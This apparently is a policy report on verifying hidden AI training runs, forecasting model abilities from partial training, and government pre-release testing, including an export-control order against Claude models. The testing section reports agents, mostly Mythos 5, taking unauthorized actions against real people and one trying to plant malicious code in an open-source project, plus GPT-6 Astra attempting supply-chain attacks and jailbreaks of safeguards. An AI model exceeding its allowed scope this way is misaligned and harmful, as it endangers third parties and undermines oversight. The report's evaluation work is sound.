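| Hidden run's share of the chips | Chance of finding it with 100 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose chips at random and the company can't predict their choice. It also assumes that examining a chip reliably shows whether it took part in the run, which would require secure records that chips don't yet keep. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a copy about once every ten days. If the inspectors look at the past 30 days, about 5% of the chips in the hidden run will have saved nothing in that period, which lowers the chance of finding the run from 99.4% to 99.2%.

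The most important assumption is that the list of chips is complete. If half of the hidden run's chips were missing from the list, the chance of detecting the run would fall to about 93%. If all of them were missing, the chance would be zero, no matter how many chips the inspectors examined.

Until chips keep secure records, inspectors could use physical measurements to look for undeclared work in a known data center. A fast power meter might identify a training run, though a monthly electricity bill can't. In each training step, the chips calculate and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes detecting this rhythm with a meter on a data center's power supply.

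In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, the power-metering method detected at least 96% of those in data centers that claimed to be serving users. It raised a false alarm 1% of the time. The meter needs only two readings a second and reveals little beyond the site's pattern of power use. But Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use could cause false alarms.

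Frontier developers often train models openly, so a checker who finds signs of training at a site still has to know whether the declared work accounts for all of the activity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current that chips draw with the patterns of the jobs the operator has declared. The check worked when the checker had a reference pattern for every declared job. An alarm means the chips are doing something undeclared, which could be training or work unrelated to AI. The paper also cites research showing that a checker can set a much tighter upper bound on hidden compute by repeating the declared work and measuring how much power it needs.

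Monitoring a data center's network connections could show whether the results of undeclared work are leaving it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a site. The checker receives only the hashes and can later ask the operator to explain a random selection of them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop a demonstration version in a few months. It would not directly detect a hidden run whose results stay inside the building.

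The records from different sites also have to go to someone who can add them up, because developers have already trained several frontier models across multiple data centers, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

None of these devices helps with a data center that nobody knows about. Satellite images, intelligence agencies or whistleblowers might reveal one, and records from chip factories might show that chips are missing. But Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and governments might not be able to locate many of them.

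IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommended in 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security keep track of sales of US chips. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification technology and coordinate building a fully verifiable data center.

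## How well does a partly trained model predict the finished one?

Suppose a regulator has confirmed that the example run's loss curve is genuine up to day 50 (March 11), halfway through pretraining. It wants to know what the finished model will be able to do in July. It needs two forecasts, one of the loss at the end of pretraining and one of the abilities that go with that loss. Developers can forecast the final loss of their own runs quite accurately. Forecasts of abilities are much less reliable, particularly for abilities that smaller models don't have at all.

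### Forecasting the final loss

During pretraining, loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to fit the best-known one, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

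L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's loss when pretraining ends.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training.
- E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from finished runs.

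The rounded 2022 values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The example run fits a model with 10^12 parameters that has processed 29 trillion tokens by day 50 and 58 trillion by day 100. The law then gives:

Day 50: L ≈ 1.69 + 0.0338 + 0.0698 ≈ 1.794

Day 100: L ≈ 1.69 + 0.0338 + 0.0575 ≈ 1.781

Fifty days of training on 100,000 chips lowers the loss by only about 0.012, which raises the model's typical probability for the correct token from 16.6% to 16.8%.

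These figures show only the shape of the curve. The largest models in the 2022 experiments had about 16 billion parameters, roughly a sixtieth of the number assumed here. Loss also depends on the text, which is how the K2 flagship's loss of 0.98 could be well below the supposed minimum of 1.69.

Even the constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, recovered the original constants to more decimal places. Using them changes the example run's halfway loss from 1.788 to 1.777, so rounding alone accounts for a shift about half as large as the change the law is supposed to predict. The paper also refitted the law and got a B of about 2,085 instead of 411, with a very wide margin of error. Part of that difference is harmless within the range of the data, because a larger B combined with a larger b can give similar losses there, but the forecasts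 diverge outside that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in compute grew between the models used for fitting and those being forecast.

Developers avoid much of this trouble by fitting a scaling law to their own small models, trained with the same methods and data as the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the classic example, a forecast of GPT-4's final loss based on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

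A developer with results from smaller training runs can roughly predict a large run's final loss without waiting until the run is half done. Its staff use the loss on day 50 mainly to check their forecast. A regulator without those results has to make its prediction from the large run's loss curve.

### Why a mid-run reading is too high

On day 50, the developer would see a loss higher than 1.794 because of the learning rate, since the run would still have 50 days of pretraining left. The Chinchilla law describes finished runs, so 1.794 is the loss of a model whose developer had planned from the start to stop at 29 trillion tokens.

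The learning rate sets how far the software adjusts the parameters after each batch. A high rate speeds up learning but makes the parameters keep overshooting their best values. Developers therefore lower the rate as training goes on, and many now leave most of the reduction until near the end. When the rate comes down, the overshooting shrinks and the loss drops faster than the earlier loss curve suggests.

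An analyst who extended the curve from day 50 would therefore tend to underestimate the finished model. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that an influential earlier study made a similar mistake. It treated mid-run losses as if they came from finished runs, they argue, and so underestimated how well models do with less data. This contributed to the study's advice that developers use extra compute mostly to make models bigger.

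Newer laws include the learning rate. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, use a formula of this form for the loss at step t:

L(t) = L₀ + K × S(t)^(−c) − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, and it replaces the token count as the measure of progress. R(t) is the additional fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. It grows with each reduction, with a delay. L₀, K and c are constants to fit, and R(t) contains a few more.

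Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three training runs of up to 24,000 steps. They then predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules, including some three times as long, with an average error of about 0.004 to 0.005. That is impressive, but still at least a third of the 0.012 drop in the example run's loss over the second half of pretraining. Their models had 25 to 400 million parameters, so the error on a frontier model could be quite different.

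The scaling law also requires the planned learning rates for the rest of the run. A loss curve doesn't contain these, so a regulator would have to ask for them. The regulator would also need to know about planned changes to the data, which can make the loss jump, as they did for the K2 flagship.

Someone who has the checkpoints can correct for a learning rate that is still high by adjusting the model itself instead of its training curve. One way is to copy the model, lower the learning rate on the copy and train it for a while longer, but this takes extra compute. Another way, which takes less compute, is to average the parameters of several recent checkpoints so that their overshoots partly cancel out. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averages of checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate performed about as well as a model whose rate had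 been lowered. *WSM* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for why averaging has nearly the same effect as lowering the rate.

Developers now average checkpoints in large runs. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than single ones across 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. The gap narrowed once the rate fell. A regulator that tested one checkpoint from the middle of such a run would therefore underrate the model by a few points, even with well-designed tests.

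### How a tiny fall in loss can hide a large gain in ability

Even a fall of 0.012 in loss can reflect a large improvement on a few hard tokens, because loss is an average over all tokens and most are easy to predict. A half-trained model already predicts spelling, grammar and common phrases well. If the entire fall came from one token in a hundred, such as the key steps in technical arguments, the loss on those tokens would fall by 1.2, and the model's typical probability for the correct token would more than triple.

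Small gains also add up over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

If the model's success rate at each step rises to 99.2%, it completes the task 45% of the time, even though its average loss on those steps has fallen by just 0.012. Real tasks are more forgiving because a model can notice and correct some of its mistakes, but many of the tasks that worry governments involve long sequences of steps.

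Loss can also fall without any gain in the abilities that matter to a regulator. How closely loss tracks ability depends largely on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models pretrained on the same mixture of data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, length of training or design. Developers often change that mixture late in pretraining, so loss can stop predicting ability just when the model is acquiring its more advanced skills.

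The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions about conversations. Which collection seemed to give better results at a given loss depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or computer code. A developer that could choose the text used to measure the loss it reports could therefore make a run look more or less advanced to a regulator without falsifying anything.

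### Are sudden abilities real?

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called such abilities "emergent". Small models do no better than chance at a task, but models past some level of size or compute do much better. If such abilities are common, nobody can forecast a dangerous skill from a half-trained model, because the skill can't be measured yet.

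In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the test. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. On the 100-step task, a model that improved from 90% to 94% success at each step would still almost never finish, so a graph of completed tasks would stay flat and then shoot up, even if success per step rose steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities improved smoothly when scored with partial credit.

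Others think the scoring explains only part of the effect. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level. They don't think the choice of metric fully accounts for this. Lu and colleagues argued that the abilities combine memory and knowledge of language with the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and aren't truly new. Lourie and colleagues also note that some sudden improvements remain when researchers change the metric.

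Whether anything measurable changes before the dangerous ability appears matters more to a government than how this debate is resolved. An attack on a power grid that fails at the last step does little damage, so a jump in completed attacks is a real jump in danger even if the success rate on each step rose smoothly. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, someone who can query the model could track its success rate on each step and predict the jump, but a regulator who sees only a loss curve could not.

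If Du and colleagues are right, the loss curve could warn of an ability only if an earlier model gained that ability at a known loss on the same text. Nobody knows in advance the loss at which a new ability will appear.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a different problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. A model can assign more probability to the correct option than it did before and still get the question wrong, because the probability it assigns to one of the wrong options has grown even more. To forecast the model's score, an analyst has to predict the probability of every option, not just the correct one.

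### How accurate are forecasts of test scores?

Lourie and colleagues give the most pessimistic estimate. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, scores jumped, fluctuated, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or got worse.

The results also varied between research groups. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models showed a clean trend, while another's improved and then declined, even though both groups had used several of the same datasets. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used only other researchers' models and say that better methods might solve some of these problems.

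A team at Apple got much better results under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They skipped the loss and predicted the score directly from compute:

−ln Q = K/C^c

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, C is training compute, and K and c are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first adjusted Q for guessing. The team fitted the law to smaller models, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on grade-school math problems, was 5.6 points. The team argues that forecasting loss first and then using it to predict the score is less accurate, because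 any error in the loss forecast carries over to the score forecast.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the data and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. They also left out results less than 5 points above chance, so their law applies only after a model has shown some ability. A developer with a consistent family of small models is in a position similar to theirs. An outsider comparing models from different companies is closer to the situation Lourie and colleagues describe. Scale limits both, because the example run uses nearly 9,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the Apple tests.

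These studies forecast a large model from small ones. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) come closer to the regulator's problem by forecasting a single run from its own early checkpoints. They used OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They forecast its final scores on ten benchmarks from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million steps. In the example run, that share of pretraining would be complete on day 6.

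Forecasts based on loss missed the final score by 5.9 percentage points on average, and those based on compute missed by 5.5. The best method missed by 2.4 points. It measures how well the partly trained model predicts each token of solutions written by a stronger model. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the solution so far, so this method can detect progress while the test score is still flat.

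The new method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the loss-based forecast was almost exactly right and the new method was off by 4.9 points. All ten benchmarks were fairly simple multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues did not forecast scores on hard reasoning problems or on tasks where the model acts as an agent, which are closer to what governments worry about.

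Even for the loss-based forecast, Patel and colleagues had to test the early checkpoints on every benchmark to learn how loss related to each score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses past test scores, which it feeds to a neural network along with the model's losses on individual tokens to predict future scores. It uses individual losses because averaging them hides useful information. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a conventional curve.

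A developer can also fine-tune an early checkpoint on examples of the task it wants to forecast. A half-trained model may have most of a skill and still score near zero because it doesn't follow instructions or use the right format, and a little targeted training fixes this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) mentions research which found that training on the test or target task made scores look more predictable but could distort comparisons between models from different periods. A good score after fine-tuning shows what someone could get out of the checkpoint with some effort, which may differ from what the finished model will do without that extra training.

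### Forecasting reinforcement learning from its early part

Measurements taken during pretraining partly predict how a model will perform after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared models with different amounts of pretraining and found that a lower pretraining loss strongly predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss was a weaker predictor of scores just before reinforcement learning, so tests at that point could be misleading about which models would do best after it.

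Once reinforcement learning is under way, its early results can help forecast the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^k)

P(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C. P₀ is the share it solved at the start, and P_max is the ceiling P(C) approaches. C_half is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from P₀ to P_max, and k sets how steep the curve is.

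In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and predicted the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling. If the developer of the example run spread its reinforcement learning evenly over post-training, it could make a similar forecast on day 130, when half of that learning is done and internal use begins.

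The conditions favored accurate prediction, however. The test problems came from the same collection of math problems as the training data, and Khatri and colleagues had chosen the training method partly for its stability. Some other methods became unstable. Others performed better early on but leveled off at a lower score, so an early lead did not reliably predict the final result. The experiment was also small by commercial standards, since a cluster with as many chips as the example run's would use 100,000 GPU-hours in one hour.

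*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested both kinds of forecast on mathematics tasks. It predicted the rest of a model's loss curve from the early training steps, and used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

Forecasts are less dependable for skills outside the training material. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on math problems and another on math and coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Their forecasts were reliable for math but much less reliable for coding and planning.

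Both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one that keeps rising at a constant rate each time compute doubles fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on math stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the other model leveled off and the simpler curve increasingly overestimated its scores. A good fit to past results would therefore, on its own, give a regulator little reason to trust a curve's predictions.

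When Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same math problems, many scores on other subjects rose in one model and fell in the other. A developer that trains a model to solve math problems therefore can't assume that the model's hacking skill will rise, fall or stay the same, even if an earlier model offers a precedent.

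The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On many math tests, it raised success with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024. An attacker who can check results automatically can make many attempts, so a forecast of ordinary test scores could overstate or understate the growth in risk.

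### What a developer can forecast and a regulator can't

The table shows how much each kind of information adds to a forecast. Each row assumes access to everything in the rows above it.

| Information held | What it helps to forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve and total compute | A rough final loss | The learning rate biases the reading, and nothing links loss to particular abilities |
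| Planned learning rates, notes on data changes, and loss on a fixed text | A more precise final loss | Still no link to particular abilities |
| Test scores from several points in the run | Final scores on the same tests | Many tasks don't follow a simple curve |
| Checkpoints | Progress on tasks the model still fails | The best evidence comes from one fairly small model |
| Results of smaller runs with the same methods | Final loss and many scores, before the large run starts | Abilities that none of the smaller models have |

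A developer has everything in the table. A regulator that receives only a loss curve and a compute total has just the top row, and can predict little more than that the model will probably improve somewhat. It also can't reliably compare the model with a competitor's, even if both companies measure loss on the same text. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models by their loss on a shared sample of web text and compared the order with the models' scores on hard reasoning tests. The average correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they used measurements from worked solutions instead, it was 0.81.

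Total compute has a similar weakness. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* points out that post-training can change a model's scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

A regulator could partly overcome this disadvantage by asking for the developer's own forecasts. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its success at writing short computer programs, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The company said it planned to record predictions for more abilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

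If developers filed such forecasts when they notified a government of a run, officials could compare them with the results as training went on. Officials would have reason to ask questions if a model did much better than its developer had predicted, even if they couldn't have made the forecast themselves. But the method only works for tasks that small models sometimes complete. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest programming problems because the small models solved them too rarely to estimate a trend. A forecast of dangerous abilities would also have to leave out any task that no small model could yet do.

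## How much time have government testers had before release?

Government testers have examined many frontier models before release, but neither they nor the developers usually publish the date access began. The public can often learn that a test took place and roughly what it found, but not how long it lasted.

UK AISI began building its testing team in November 2023, and an early AISI blog post mentions several pre-release tests. In 2024, the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release on December 5. They published their results weeks later and cautioned that their testing time had been limited.

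In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its staff and outside testers from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

### What the agreements promise

In the United States, testing before release depends on agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

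NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions no minimum testing period and no deadline for handing over a model. The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterward and do research with the developers. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

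CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Its announcement doesn't specify how many took place before release, list the models, or give the length of each test.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, writes that CAISI's experts may lack the classified information or hacking expertise of US national security agencies. More testing time would not fully make up for that.

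UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, and it has sometimes had access well before release. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers also received early safeguards and internal security information, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its defenses.

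This cooperation didn't guarantee access to later models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable US organizations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release two days later, so the exclusion may have been an isolated decision by Anthropic.

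### The record so far

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes unusually clearly which versions testers received. The two models share the same parameters, but Fable 5, which is for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations. UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 to measure its hacking ability, and separately tried to break the final version of Fable 5's safeguards.

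None of the tests in the table appears to have a public start date, so the exact number of days testers had before release is known only in cases where they had none.

| Model | Government tester | Release | Testing time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US and UK institutes | October 22, 2024 | Not public | Pre-release version |
| OpenAI o1 | US and UK institutes | December 5, 2024 | Not public | Pre-release version |
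| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | April 2026, to a limited group | Not public | Early-access version; a newer checkpoint by May |
| Claude Mythos 5, hacking ability | UK AISI | June 9, 2026 | Not public | Early checkpoints |
| Claude Fable 5, safeguards | UK AISI | June 9, 2026 | At least two days; still testing at release | Final launch version |
| Claude Fable 5, safeguards | US government | June 9, 2026 | Some time in the preceding weeks | Not public |
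| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | September 1, 2026 | Zero days | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | September 3, 2026 | Not public | Not public |

Outside evaluators, including private ones, have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks and about three months after the model's launch.

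Testers may get more time when a developer delays a release for its own reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. It isn't clear how much of that time UK AISI had with the model.

### What can testers do in days, weeks or months?

A few days can be enough for testers to find a weakness, but often not enough to learn how serious it is. Within hours of getting access to Fable 5's safeguards, UK AISI's team found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around them, that made it answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long task. UK AISI described these as interim results from "a compressed testing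 window".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did a similarly quick check of whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. It gave a pre-release version 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. To be more confident, it wanted more time, as well as harder tests and more information from the developer.

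Longer access lets testers repeat difficult tasks. UK AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. Mythos 5 completed one range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. On a better-defended range that takes 23 steps to complete, no model had got past step 21. UK AISI thought the models would probably do better if they were allowed to process more text, so failure in a short test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

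Testers can gain time by starting on an early checkpoint, but their findings may then be out of date by launch. In UK AISI's April 2026 write-up, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed a test on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

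Anthropic faced the same trade-off in its own testing. It used an earlier version of Mythos 5 for expert red-teaming and for trials of whether the model could help people plan biological or chemical attacks. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but didn't compare the two directly. Such trials require recruiting specialists and having other experts grade their work, so they are hard to fit between the end of training and release.

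Some problems have appeared only after release. On July 28, 2026, seven weeks after Mythos 5's launch, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents in ten runs took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to Ticong, and one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the test did not reflect ordinary commercial use.

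The number of runs mattered here as well as the date. About 8% of them included an unauthorized action. At that rate, a tester who made only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(1 − 10/122)^10 ≈ 0.43

A tester with enough chips can run the right test many times in a day, but someone has to build it first. On September 28, UK AISI published results from a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 25 days earlier. In simulations, Astra attempted unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Earlier access would have helped testers find this before release only if the evaluation had been ready.

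### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed a review of up to 90 days instead of 30, though developers could have offered less time. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked copy. The draft also made the review voluntary, and it ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the final order.

President Trump planned to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned him that the reviews could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls*. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of the US lead over China. Kahn writes that Sacks also feared a voluntary review would work like a licensing system and that a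 future administration could easily make it mandatory.

Others saw no need for any review. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

The draft had supporters in the industry and in Trump's party. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored voluntary vetting. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives wanted to go further and have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, 79% supported government testing before release. These figures don't show support for any particular number of days.

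Senior aides then revived the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models would only become more powerful and that it couldn't put off a framework forever. Companies had objected that 90 days was too burdensome in such a fast-moving industry. Some industry officials reportedly wanted as few as 14 days, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. But some participants in the negotiations wanted mandatory testing. A source told Axios that Sacks secured both the shorter window and the voluntary approach (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

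Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). None of the reported arguments for 90, 30 or 14 days relied on an estimate of how long particular tests take.

The example run shows what was at stake. Suppose the developer has no trusted partners and releases the model to everyone on July 29.

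| Length of the review | Opening date | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | April 30 (day 100) | Pretraining has just ended |
| 30 days | June 29 (day 160) | Post-training has just ended |
| 14 days | July 15 (day 176) | Post-training ended 16 days ago |

Sacks's argument holds for this run, because the developer already planned to wait 30 days after post-training. A 90-day review of the finished model would have postponed release to September 27. The developer could have kept its original date by giving the government access from April 30, but testers would have started with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They would have needed new versions as training went on. The choice between 90 and 30 days was therefore partly about whether the government would see unfinished models.

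A legal summary on Mondaq suggested that even the 30-day review might be nearly mandatory in practice, because companies that declined could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used much stronger powers against a company that had cooperated with government testers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organizations to attack Fable 5's safeguards. These groups and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most of the abilities the safeguards were supposed to block.

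It is less clear whether the government approved the launch. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had completed testing with the government and received approval to deploy Fable 5, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Any such approval must have been informal, because the executive order did not create a power to license models and agencies had not yet designed the review framework.

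Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. According to the same source, officials told the company at 1 p.m. that Friday to withdraw them because of a national security threat, gave no details and set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

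According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the department did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. The law lets Commerce tell a company privately that certain activities require a license. The department has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security considers the breadth of this order unprecedented.

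The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique involved only routine defensive work. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own reasoning.

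On June 26, two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners.

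Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Would a longer review have prevented the order?

The timing somewhat supports a longer review. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to study the Amazon report, train the classifier and satisfy the government. If someone had found the technique at the start of a 30-day review, Anthropic could have fixed the problem before launch without withdrawing a product from its users. A 30-day review would have had to begin on May 10, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

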